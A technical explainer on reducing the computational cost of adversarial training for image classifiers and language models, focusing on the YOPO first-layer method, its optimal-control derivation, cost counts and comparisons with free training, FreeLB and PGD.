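# Restricting the adversary to the first layer or to hidden features in adversarial training

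## Why does the adversary dominate the cost of adversarial training, and where can it be cut?

Adversarial training trains a neural network to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. At each training step, an attack alters the current inputs to raise the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered versions. This defense has held up against stronger attacks, while many others have failed, but computing the attack usually takes several times as much computation as the learning itself. Two of the shortcuts researchers have tried are running most of the attack's steps through only the network's first layer and altering the network's internal activations instead of the input.

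A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which combines a list of numbers using adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first list holds the pixel values and the last holds one score per class. A loss function turns these scores and the correct label into a number that is high when the network gives the right class a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Backpropagation computes the gradient one layer at a time, working backwards from the loss. If the computation continues down to the pixels, it also gives the gradient with respect to the input, which an attacker needs. A full pass is one forward and one backward computation through every layer, and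 it is a convenient unit for measuring computation.

### The inner maximization and its price

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input with correct label y, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The constraint limits the change in each pixel to at most ε, and the set of permitted perturbations is called the ε-ball. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8 on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. The inner maximization searches for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that perturbation. Mądry and colleagues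 justify this alternation with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at an inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole objective. Real networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but the procedure worked in their experiments. Every weight update therefore requires a new, reasonably good solution to the inner problem.

For a deep network no formula gives that solution. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

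$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\big)$$

The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel moves up or down by the same step size α. The projection Π then clips any pixel that is more than ε from its original value. PGD-r means r such steps, normally from a random starting point inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10, and with 40 steps of size 0.01 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1 and ε was 0.3. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and conjectured that no other method that uses only gradients would do much better.

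Each attack step changes the input, which changes the activations in every layer, so computing the next gradient requires another forward and backward pass through the whole network. The steps cannot run in parallel because each starts from the previous step's result. PGD-r therefore takes r full passes for the attack and one more for the weights, so PGD-10 needs about 11 times as much computation per weight update as ordinary training.

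Measured times roughly match the count of r + 1 full passes per update for r attack steps. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) timed three methods on the same hardware. An epoch, or one run through the training data, took 13.08 seconds with one full pass per update, 25.36 seconds with two, and 104.94 seconds with the eight that PGD-7 requires. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the same r + 1 count, but its PGD-7 run took 5,418 minutes against 780 for ordinary training, about seven times as long rather than eight. An attack step needs no gradients for the weights, which may explain some of the difference.

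### Taking fewer steps

The obvious way to reduce computation is to use a smaller r. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the extreme case, taking a single step of size ε and needing only two full passes. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger ε, networks trained on FGSM examples showed no robustness to PGD.

Wong and colleagues showed that FGSM training can still work under some conditions. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with FGSM and attacked them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. When each training attack started at δ = 0, accuracy under PGD was 0.00%. Starting from a random point raised it to 44.01%, and a step a quarter larger than ε raised it to 46.06%, but doubling the step returned it to 0.00%. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which a network training on one-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks partway through training.

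The collapse is quick and hard to notice. In one run in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network still classified the FGSM examples correctly. Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the fall took only 75 batches, during which accuracy on unaltered images kept rising.

Several repairs for one-step training now exist. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) varies the size of the single step according to the curvature of the loss. Pan monitors robustness on held-out images and, when it drops, resets the weights to their running average. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, Pan's method slightly outperformed a multi-step reference method with roughly half the computation. One-step training is thus a serious competitor, and any other shortcut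 has to be compared with it as well as with PGD.

### Three ways to make the attack cheaper

Instead of taking fewer steps, the adversary can use less computation per step. Papers report savings from three sources, which are easy to confuse because all of them appear in the results as a speed-up.

The first is a shorter gradient path. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is a product with one factor for each layer. An attack can hold most of these factors fixed for a few steps and recompute only the rest. *You Only Propagate Once* (YOPO; Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in its first-layer method. The steps that reuse old factors are only approximately right in direction, because those factors become outdated as the perturbation changes.

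Adversarial training can also be made faster by reusing gradients that backpropagation already computes. In the "free" training of Shafahi and colleagues, each backward pass yields gradients for both the weights and the pixels, and the algorithm applies both. This allows only one attack step per pass. To build a stronger perturbation, they train on the same batch m times in a row, keep the perturbation between repeats, and divide the number of epochs by m to keep the total work constant. With m = 8, training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training. Every gradient comes from a full pass and nothing is frozen, although each perturbation lags one weight update behind the network it attacks. The method is still used, for instance in *Defense That Attacks* (2025). YOPO also reuses gradients, since each of its full passes contributes to the weight update, so its total speed-up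 does not measure the effect of the first-layer restriction alone.

The third saving, replacing a discrete search with gradient ascent, matters for language models. A prompt consists of tokens (words or fragments of words). Tokens can't change by small amounts, so an attack on text has to try many substitutions. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) perturbs the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, and can therefore use ordinary gradient steps. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on a discrete search, needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward computations for one adversarial example, while the continuous attack needs 10 of each. A weight update took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2 on a batch of 256 examples, and 3.2 seconds with the continuous attack on a batch of 64, which makes the continuous method about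 120 times faster per example. This only brings language models to the point where image classifiers started. Ten gradient steps still make training about ten times slower than training without an attack, as Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge.

### Where the gradient is recomputed and where the perturbation sits

The word "restricted" covers two different changes to the attack. The network can be written as g(f(x)), where f is the first layer and g is everything after it. A first-layer adversary still evaluates g(f(x + δ)). It saves computation on the gradient of g, but δ still changes the pixels within the same ε-ball, so the result is an image that a real attacker could submit. At worst, the attack is weaker than PGD with the same number of steps, and the network trains on examples that are too easy.

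The other change moves the perturbation from the input to the hidden activations. The attack now works on g(f(x) + η), where the hidden perturbation η is a bounded change to the activations, or on the corresponding expression for a deeper layer. Even if the gradient is exact and the search is thorough, the altered activations may be ones that no permitted image would produce. The bound on η is also measured in different units from ε, so the two have no fixed relation. A failure here would come from training against the wrong set of perturbations, which more attack steps would not fix.

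The two restrictions also save computation at opposite ends of the network. A first-layer adversary skips the layers above the first. A hidden perturbation leaves the activations below it unchanged, so the attack skips those layers but must recompute all the layers above, which saves almost nothing per step if the perturbation is near the input. This helps to explain an estimate by He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, that an eight-step attack still accounts for about two-thirds of the computation when language models are trained on hidden perturbations. For such models, the large saving comes from avoiding the search over tokens, and the choice of layer adds comparatively little.

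### Testing on real inputs

These methods should be compared by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation size. The attack has to be strong and act on real inputs. Accuracy under the restricted attack used in training is not enough, because a network can learn to withstand only that attack, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. For language models, the corresponding measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply, and the attack has to consist of actual text.

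An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because an input that survives it may fall to a better one. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Besides overstating robustness, a weak attack can make it appear to rise while it is falling. During the collapse that Pan recorded, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 fell towards zero. The network's loss surface had become so distorted that a few short steps rarely found adversarial examples, which is known as gradient masking.

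Even PGD with many steps can overestimate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace this to two causes. PGD uses a fixed step size, and its results depend heavily on the value chosen. It also usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the correct class approaches one. Multiplying all class scores by a large constant changes none of the network's decisions, but it can push that probability so close to one that the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow.

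Their remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that leaves the user no settings to tune:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD on a second loss, the difference of logits ratio, which divides one gap between class scores by another, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
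- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, again for nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores and no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

The first three attacks run for 100 iterations each. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety matters because a single attack can greatly overestimate robustness. For one published CIFAR-10 classifier, APGD on the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the full set lowered it to 40.22%. Croce and Hein retested 49 published classifiers and found less robustness than originally reported in all but one case, with a difference of more than ten percentage points in 13 cases.

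AutoAttack is still a common test in 2026, but it takes so much computation that some researchers run a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results on a quarter of the test images, with 40 attack steps instead of 100.

The attack used for evaluation can change whether a faster training method looks more robust than a slower one. Shafahi and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 46.82% for free training and 45.84% for PGD-7 training under PGD-20, which suggests that free training loses no robustness. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on published models from the same two methods and found the opposite order, with 41.47% for free training and 44.04% for PGD training.

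## How does You Only Propagate Once attack through the first layer alone?

You Only Propagate Once (YOPO) splits the input gradient into two factors, one that depends on the whole network and one that depends only on the first layer and takes much less computation. It recomputes the first-layer factor at every attack step but the whole-network factor only occasionally, so it can update the perturbation several times for each full pass through the network.

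### Splitting the input gradient

Let f₀ be the first layer and g everything after it. Write h for the activations that leave f₀, and ℓ for the loss as a function of the output and the correct label. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell\big(g(f_0(x+\delta)),y\big)=J(x+\delta)^{\top}p,\qquad p=\nabla_h\,\ell\big(g(h),y\big)\ \text{ at }\ h=f_0(x+\delta)$$

Here J is the Jacobian of the first layer, a table of how fast each of its outputs changes with each pixel. The vector p lists how fast the loss changes with each of those outputs. Computing p takes a forward pass through every layer to get the loss, then a backward pass through all of g. Multiplying p by the transposed Jacobian involves only the first layer.

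PGD recomputes both p and the Jacobian J at each step. Zhang and colleagues compute p once, then hold it constant for the next n steps and recompute only J. They call p a slack variable, though "frozen gradient" describes it better. While p is constant, J⊤p is the gradient of p·f₀(x + δ), a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs, so these steps increase that sum instead of the loss. In effect, they replace everything after the first layer with its linear approximation at the last full pass. The approximation is good for small changes in the first layer's output h and usually worsens as h moves further. If the first layer is purely linear, the extra steps may add little.

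### One weight update, step by step

YOPO-m-n works on each batch of images in m rounds, with n cheap updates per round:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation, with each pixel's change uniform between −ε and ε.
2. Run a full pass at x + δ and store p.
3. With p fixed, update δ n times through the first layer.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the new δ, and add it to a running total U.
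5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been m rounds, starting each round from the δ that the previous one reached.
6. Change the weights once, by a small step against U.

Each update in step 3 has the form of a PGD step with p held fixed:

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(J(x+\delta)^{\top}p\big)\Big)$$

The algorithm as printed in the paper by Zhang and colleagues omits both the sign and the projection Π, as a conference reviewer noticed. Both belong there, because δ could leave the ε-ball without the projection, and the step size in the CIFAR-10 experiments, 2 on the brightness scale, is typical for sign steps.

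The weights stay the same throughout the m rounds, so all the perturbations for a batch attack the same network. Zhang and colleagues tested two settings on CIFAR-10, YOPO-5-3 and YOPO-3-5. YOPO-5-3 computes p five times and moves the perturbation three times after each, for a total of 15 moves. YOPO-3-5 also makes 15 moves but computes p only three times. Zhang and colleagues suggest YOPO-5-2, which makes 10 moves, as a substitute for PGD-10, and report that in practice m × n needs to be only a little larger than the number of PGD steps it replaces.

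Step 4 is a second departure from PGD training, which trains the weights on only the final perturbation. YOPO trains them on the perturbation from the end of every round. Because U is a sum of m gradients, Zhang and colleagues divide the initial learning rate by m, setting it to 0.2/m on CIFAR-10. Their conference poster lists the split and the reuse of intermediate examples as separate sources of speedup.

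There is less evidence for the second source. You Only Propagate Once argues that the reuse allows several updates per iteration and might therefore reduce the number of epochs. The same reviewer replied that the printed algorithm changes the weights only once per batch, and that none of the experiments included a plot of the loss against the number of epochs.

### Adversarial training as a differential game

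The chain rule is enough to derive YOPO, and Zhang and colleagues present that derivation in their slides as the simpler way to understand it. Their paper starts instead from optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time at the lowest cost. In a rocket flight, for example, the state is the rocket's position and speed, the control is the thrust at each moment, and the cost might be the fuel burned plus a penalty for missing the target.

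A neural network fits the same description if each layer counts as one step of time. The activations xₜ are the state, and the weights θₜ of layer t are the control, because they determine how the state changes: xₜ₊₁ = fₜ(xₜ, θₜ). The loss at the last layer is the penalty for missing the target, and a regularizer Rₜ, such as a penalty on large weights, corresponds to the fuel. The analogy is especially close for residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input, just as each step of Euler's method for solving a differential equation adds a small change to the current state.

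Adversarial training adds a second control, the perturbation, with the opposite aim. Optimal control with two opposed controls is a differential game. For a batch of B images and a network of T layers, the game is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\ell_i(x_{i,T})+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R_t(x_{i,t};\theta_t)\Big]$$

$$\text{with}\quad x_{i,1}=f_0(x_{i,0}+\delta_i,\theta_0),\qquad x_{i,t+1}=f_t(x_{i,t},\theta_t)\ \text{ for } t\ge 1$$

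One player chooses the weights of every layer to lower the total, and the other chooses the perturbations, which act only at the first time step, to raise it.

Pontryagin's maximum principle, named after the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin, gives conditions that an optimal control must satisfy. It breaks one large problem spread over time into a small problem for each time step. To do this it introduces a costate p, which works like a list of prices: it states how much a small change in each component of the state is worth to the final result. Each time step then has its own objective, the Hamiltonian:

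$$H_t(x,p,\theta_t)=p\cdot f_t(x,\theta_t)-\tfrac1B R_t(x,\theta_t)$$

The first term values the next state at the given prices, and the second subtracts the immediate cost of the control. In the version for adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues prove, an optimal solution meets the following conditions:

- The state runs forward through xₜ₊₁ = fₜ(xₜ, θₜ), starting from x₀ + δ. This is an ordinary forward computation.
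- The costate runs backward. It starts at the last layer as −∇ℓ/B, and at each earlier layer it is the gradient of that layer's Hamiltonian with respect to x. This is backpropagation with the sign reversed.
- The weights of each layer maximize that layer's Hamiltonian, summed over the batch.
- The perturbations minimize the Hamiltonian of the first layer.

The conditions on the first layer's weights and on the perturbation combine into one pair of inequalities, where an asterisk marks a value at the optimum:

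$$\sum_i H_0(x_i+\delta_i,\,p^*_{i,1},\,\theta^*_0)\ \ge\ \sum_i H_0(x_i+\delta^*_i,\,p^*_{i,1},\,\theta^*_0)\ \ge\ \sum_i H_0(x_i+\delta^*_i,\,p^*_{i,1},\,\theta_0)$$

The left inequality holds for every permitted perturbation and the right one for every choice of first-layer weights. The adversary minimizes H₀ because the costate is the negative of the loss gradient, so minimizing H₀ means maximizing the weighted sum that YOPO's first-layer steps increase. Zhang and colleagues use p for the gradient when describing the algorithm and for its negative in the theory.

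These conditions depend on one another, so the general form of YOPO satisfies them in turn. It runs the state forward and the costate backward, chooses the perturbation that minimizes H₀ with the costate held fixed, and repeats this m times before it adjusts the weights. Because no practical method finds the exact minimum, YOPO takes n gradient steps instead. It also replaces the exact maximization over the weights with a gradient step, which for ordinary training is equivalent to gradient descent.

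### Why only the first layer's condition contains the perturbation

Zhang and colleagues summarize the theorem by saying that the perturbation is "only coupled with" the first layer's weights. This follows from their setup of the game, in which the perturbation is an argument only of the first layer's function, f₀, and so appears only in the Hamiltonian H₀. The perturbation still influences the later layers, with the state carrying that influence forward and the costate carrying it back.

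The reviewer who noticed the missing projection also asked why the algorithm has to update p at all if the adversary is coupled with the first layer alone. It has to because changing the perturbation changes the activations in every layer and, with them, the costate p. In the theorem, p* is the costate along the path that starts from the optimal perturbation. With p* held fixed, no other perturbation does better in the first layer's problem. The theorem therefore gives a condition that the optimal perturbation satisfies, but it does not imply that a p computed at one perturbation is still correct at another.

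In a one-pixel example, let x = 0.45 and ε = 0.1, let the first layer double its input, so that h = 2(x + δ), and let the loss be (h − 1)². The loss gradient p is then 2(h − 1). At δ = 0, h is 0.9 and p is −0.2, so the steps that reuse this p lower δ until it reaches −0.1. The loss there is 0.09, the highest value in the permitted range. Recomputing p at this point gives −0.6, and −0.1 is still the permitted δ that maximizes p·h, so the condition holds.

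If δ starts at 0.08 instead, h is 1.06 and p is +0.12, so the steps raise δ to 0.1, where the loss is only 0.01. The recomputed p is 0.2, and δ = 0.1 also satisfies the condition. The gradient thus changes sign within the ε-ball, even though the perturbation enters only through the first layer. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a poor local maximum can meet it. PGD can also end at such a maximum.

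The theorem also rests on assumptions that real networks may violate. It requires every layer to be twice continuously differentiable, but as another reviewer pointed out, the residual networks in the experiments use ReLU, which has a kink at zero. It also requires that, for a given input, the outputs a layer can produce as its weights vary form a convex set, meaning one without dents or holes. Zhang and colleagues call this assumption extremely weak. However, their proof applies the principle a second time with the perturbation as the control, and that step requires the outputs the perturbation can reach to form a convex set too. A linear first layer meets this requirement because a linear map turns the ε-ball into another convex set, but a nonlinear first layer may not.

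The theory also does not single out one layer as the right place to split. If the first two layers counted as one time step, the same theorem would apply to the pair, with the costate taken one layer higher. An algorithm built on that version would freeze less of the network and need more computation for each step between full backpropagations. The maximum principle thus suggests many possible splits, and only experiments can show how much accuracy the attack loses at each. A third reviewer mentioned older ways of shortening backpropagation, developed for recurrent networks, which might also reduce the computation needed for attacks. The paper does not compare YOPO with them.

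### Counting the cost

Let c be the first layer's share of the computation in a full pass. One round of YOPO takes one full pass and n computations through the first layer, so m rounds cost

$$m(1+nc)$$

full passes. For YOPO-5-3 this is 5 + 15c, compared with 11 for PGD-10.

The value of c depends on the architecture. In the 18-layer residual network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the first layer is a convolution that turns three color channels into 64. It accounts for about 1.8 million of the network's roughly 556 million multiplications per image, which puts c near 0.003. Together, all 15 first-layer updates take about a twentieth of the computation of one full pass. Their share of running time may be larger, because running time also includes moving data in and out of memory. Even so, m largely determines how much work training takes, and increasing n adds little.

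The formula follows the paper in counting m full passes, but the step-by-step algorithm needs m + 1. It computes p at the start of each of the m rounds and the weight gradient at the end. One full pass between consecutive rounds can compute both the weight gradient for the round that just ended and p for the next, because backpropagation computes p before it reaches the first layer's weights. There are m − 1 of these shared passes, and the other two compute p at the start of the first round and the weight gradient at the end of the last.

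The general version of the algorithm, written with Hamiltonians, needs only m passes. After the last round, it trains the upper layers on stored activations and costates. It computed these before the last n updates to the perturbation, so those updates affect only the first layer's weights. The two listings are therefore slightly different algorithms, although the paper presents one as a special case of the other.

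The discrepancy matters little for comparisons with PGD, because the paper's count of r passes for PGD-r also omits the pass for the weights. The table uses c = 0.003.

| Training method | Moves of the perturbation | Full passes, paper's count | Full passes, including the last one for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| PGD-5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 15 | 5.05 | 6.05 |
| PGD-3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
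| YOPO-3-5 | 15 | 3.05 | 4.05 |

On either count, YOPO-5-3 takes about as much computation per batch as PGD-5 and a little more than half as much as PGD-10. The paper reports a larger speed-up for whole training runs, four to five times, because the YOPO runs also had fewer epochs.

### Free training as a special case

Setting n = 1 removes the approximation. Each round then computes p at the current perturbation and uses it for a single move from that point, which is an ordinary PGD step. YOPO then keeps only its reuse of intermediate perturbations to train the weights, which is also the idea behind the "free" training of Shafahi and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe free training with m repeats of each batch, which they call Free-m, as "essentially YOPO-m-1".

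Free training updates the weights at every repeat of the batch, whereas YOPO-m-1 adds up the m gradients and updates the weights once, at the end.

Zhang and colleagues chose the delay because of momentum, which makes each weight update follow a running average of recent gradients. The average normally smooths out differences between batches. If the weights change at every repeat, m gradients in a row come from the same images and can dominate the average. According to a footnote in the paper, overfitting then becomes "a serious problem".

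### The version for TRADES

Zhang and colleagues also applied the split to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that had won the robust-model track of a 2018 competition with 1,995 submissions. TRADES separates accuracy on normal images from stability under attack. With F for the whole network, its objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\Big[\ell\big(F(x),y\big)+\tfrac1\lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x),F(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

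The first term is the usual loss on the unaltered image. The second, the consistency loss, measures how far the output moves when the attack alters the image. The experiments set λ, which balances the two terms, to 1. Only the second term depends on δ, so the attack searches for a δ that changes the network's output, without using the correct label. The standard version, TRADES-10, takes ten PGD steps on this term.

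In TRADES-YOPO-m-n, the frozen gradient p is the gradient of the consistency loss with respect to the first layer's output on the altered image. The m rounds of n updates through the first layer proceed as before, but the method then updates the weights using only the final perturbation, with one gradient of the full objective. Zhang and colleagues report that adding up gradients from the intermediate perturbations did not help here.

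This version therefore isolates the effect of the first-layer split. The weight update needs one pass on the original image and another on the altered one, so TRADES-10 takes about 12 full passes per batch, TRADES-YOPO-3-4 about 5, and TRADES-YOPO-2-5 about 4. Based on these counts, training with the two YOPO versions should be 2.4 and 3 times faster than with TRADES-10. The measured speedups were 2.4 and 2.9 times, with all three methods trained for the same number of epochs.

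## Do the extra first-layer steps strengthen the attack?

YOPO-5-3 updates the perturbation 15 times with roughly the computation of five full passes. But the number of updates is a poor measure of an attack's strength, and in the residual networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the extra updates may only be equivalent to a larger step size. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *FreeLB*, a paper on adversarial training for language models, that this happens whenever the first layer is linear.

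### Why n short steps equal one long step

A linear layer computes f₀(x + δ) = W(x + δ) + b, where the matrix W and the vector b hold its weights. Its Jacobian is W at every input, so recomputing it after each move gives the same matrix again. The frozen gradient p also stays the same within a round. All n cheap updates therefore push a given pixel in the same direction, s = sign(W⊤p), and a round that starts at δ⁽⁰⁾ ends at

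$$\delta^{(n)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta^{(0)}+n\alpha\,s\big)$$

The equality still holds with clipping, which acts on each pixel separately. A pixel that reaches the edge of the ε-ball stays there, because every later update in the round pushes it outward again. For example, with a limit of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel whose change stands at 5 and is rising moves to 7, 8 and 8 in three short steps. One step of 6 would bring it to 11, which clipping reduces to 8. The equality also holds when pixels are kept within the valid brightness range, and when the update uses the gradient W⊤p instead of its sign, since the gradient is constant too.

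With a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the equality holds only while the perturbation stays inside the ball. At the surface, the projection shrinks all components by the same factor, and repeated short steps can move the perturbation along the surface. In two dimensions with radius 1, starting from (0, 1) and moving along the first axis, two steps of length 1 end at (0.92, 0.38), while one step of length 2 ends at (0.89, 0.45).

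With the CIFAR-10 settings of Zhang and colleagues, a step size of 2 and a radius of 8, the formula turns YOPO-5-3 into five steps of size 6 and YOPO-3-5 into three steps of size 10. This extends the attack's reach, because the ball is 16 wide and five PGD steps of size 2 cannot move a pixel across it, whereas YOPO-5-3 can do so in three rounds. But PGD can reach as far with no extra computation if it uses a larger step size.

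Eight updates of size 2 cover the full width of the ball, so on a linear first layer, n = 8 moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to an edge, wherever it started, and a ninth update has no effect. YOPO has then solved the first-layer problem exactly, as the general version of the algorithm in Zhang and colleagues requires in every round. The exact solution is a corner of the ε-ball and depends on the previous perturbation only through p.

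With one round (m = 1) and a linear first layer, YOPO starts at a random point, its n updates amount to one step of length nα, and it trains on the result, much like the one-step training that Wong and colleagues revived. At a step size of 2, YOPO-1-5 takes a step of 10, or 1.25ε, the length that gave Wong and colleagues the best robustness. YOPO-1-8 takes a step of 16, or 2ε, the length at which their training collapsed. Adding first-layer updates can therefore reproduce a known failure of one-step training, even though each update is small.

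### Where YOPO splits the network

Whether all this applies to YOPO depends on where its code splits the network. According to Zhu and colleagues, the original implementation splits the residual networks after their first convolution. A convolution is linear because each output is a weighted sum of nearby pixels. The smaller of the two CIFAR-10 networks also has a "pre-activation" design, which places the ReLU at the start of each residual block instead of directly after the first convolution. A split after that convolution leaves every nonlinearity in the part that YOPO freezes.

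Their description covers only the residual networks. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network of four convolutional and three fully connected layers, with ten first-layer updates per round. For this network, the outcome depends on whether the split comes before or after the first ReLU. If it comes before, the ReLU belongs to the frozen part, and the ten updates again equal one long step.

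A small example shows what changes when the first layer includes the ReLU. Let the input be a single pixel with value z = 0.5 + δ, and let the first layer have two units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(z),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(z-0.54)$$

Suppose the rest of the network gives the loss h₁ − 3h₂. This loss is linear in the two activations, so the frozen gradient p = (1, −3) is correct everywhere. The step size is 0.03, and δ is limited to 0.1. At δ = 0, the second unit is off and the gradient with respect to δ is 1, so the first two updates raise δ to 0.03 and then 0.06. At 0.06, the second unit is on and the gradient is 1 − 3 = −2, so the third update brings δ back to 0.03. The three updates together raise the loss from 0.50 to 0.53, while a single step of 0.09, which uses only the gradient at δ = 0, lowers it to 0.44.

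Here the first-layer updates are as good as full PGD steps, since they account for every nonlinearity in the network. A real network has many more nonlinear layers above the split, and p usually changes when h₂ switches on. A ReLU layer is also linear between its kinks, so if no first-layer unit switches on or off during a round, the n updates still add up to one long step. Moving the split past the first ReLU therefore helps only to the extent that changes of a few brightness levels switch units in that layer.

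### The comparison on language tasks

Zhu and colleagues tested a nonlinear split while evaluating their method, FreeLB (Free Large-Batch). FreeLB perturbs word embeddings with several PGD steps, collects the weight gradient at each step and updates the weights once with the average. It resembles YOPO-m-1, except that it collects each weight gradient before updating the perturbation, so m steps take m full passes.

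In the comparison, the first layer was everything up to the output of the first block of a Transformer, the standard architecture of language models. This makes the first-layer steps nonlinear but increases the computation they require. The comparison used RoBERTa-large, a pre-trained model with 24 such blocks, so each first-layer step takes about one twenty-fourth of the computation of a full pass, and YOPO-3-3 needs the equivalent of about 3.4 full passes per weight update instead of 3.

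They also divided the step size by n, so that the perturbation could travel the same total distance under both methods. The comparison could then show whether following the curvature of the first block improved the attack, without a longer reach affecting the result. The scores come from three tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. In RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another; in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable; and in MRPC, whether two sentences are paraphrases. The table gives medians over five runs, with standard deviations in parentheses.

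| Training | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.61 (1.67) | 67.57 (1.30) | 90.69 (0.54) |
| FreeLB-3 | 88.13 (1.21) | 71.12 (0.90) | 91.42 (0.72) |
| YOPO-3-2 | 87.05 (1.36) | 70.40 (0.91) | 90.44 (0.62) |
| YOPO-3-3 | 87.05 (0.20) | 69.91 (1.16) | 90.69 (0.37) |

The extra updates improved none of the three scores. FreeLB-3 scored 0.7 to 1.2 points higher than YOPO on all three, although most of these gaps are about one standard deviation. The comparison also somewhat favors FreeLB, because YOPO ran with settings chosen for FreeLB, and Zhu and colleagues left a full search of settings for both methods to later work. Changing how dropout was applied made about as much difference. Dropout randomly switches off units during training and normally picks new ones at each step. Keeping the same units off throughout an attack raised FreeLB's scores by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

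Zhu and colleagues ran YOPO on five other GLUE tasks with the undivided step size, so its perturbations could travel n times as far. FreeLB was still ahead, but by only 0.02 to 0.46 points. They suggest that the longer total step may explain the smaller gap. The difference in tasks may equally explain it, since no task appears in both comparisons.

All these scores measure accuracy or correlation on unaltered text. They show whether adversarial training improved the model's normal performance, which was FreeLB's aim, but not whether YOPO's perturbations were weaker. Zhu and colleagues had a more direct measure, the largest increase in loss that 2,000 PGD steps could produce near each example's embeddings, but they report it only for ordinary training, PGD training and FreeLB, not for YOPO. Their experiment is therefore evidence that the extra updates are unnecessary for better language scores,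 but only weak evidence about robustness in image classifiers.

### A bound on the error from freezing the gradient

Seidman and colleagues (2020) study this question theoretically in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*. They treat the extra first-layer steps as gradient ascent with a slightly wrong gradient and analyze how large the gradient error can become.

At the first update of a round, p is fresh and the gradient is exact. By the last update, the perturbation has moved n − 1 times since the full pass that produced p, each time by a distance proportional to the step size α. If the network is smooth, p cannot have changed by more than a constant times that distance. The error in the gradient is therefore at most

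$$C'\alpha\,(n-1)$$

where the constant C′ depends on how quickly the gradients of the network's layers can change.

Their bound on the error that remains in the inner maximization after m rounds has two parts:

$$E(m,n)=A(mn)+B\,(n-1)^2$$

A stands for a term that describes ordinary progress toward the maximum and shrinks as the total number of moves mn grows. The second term is the error from using an outdated gradient, and it disappears at n = 1, where every step uses a fresh p. More rounds reduce only the first term, while more first-layer updates per round reduce the first and increase the second. Each m therefore has a best value of n, for which Seidman and colleagues derive a formula.

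The main text omits a factor of α² that the appendix derivation keeps in the second term. With this factor, the second term still grows without limit as n increases if the step size α is fixed, but not if α shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as in the main comparison by Zhu and colleagues. For YOPO, the bound eventually becomes too pessimistic because clipping prevents any pixel from moving more than 2ε, however many updates a round contains.

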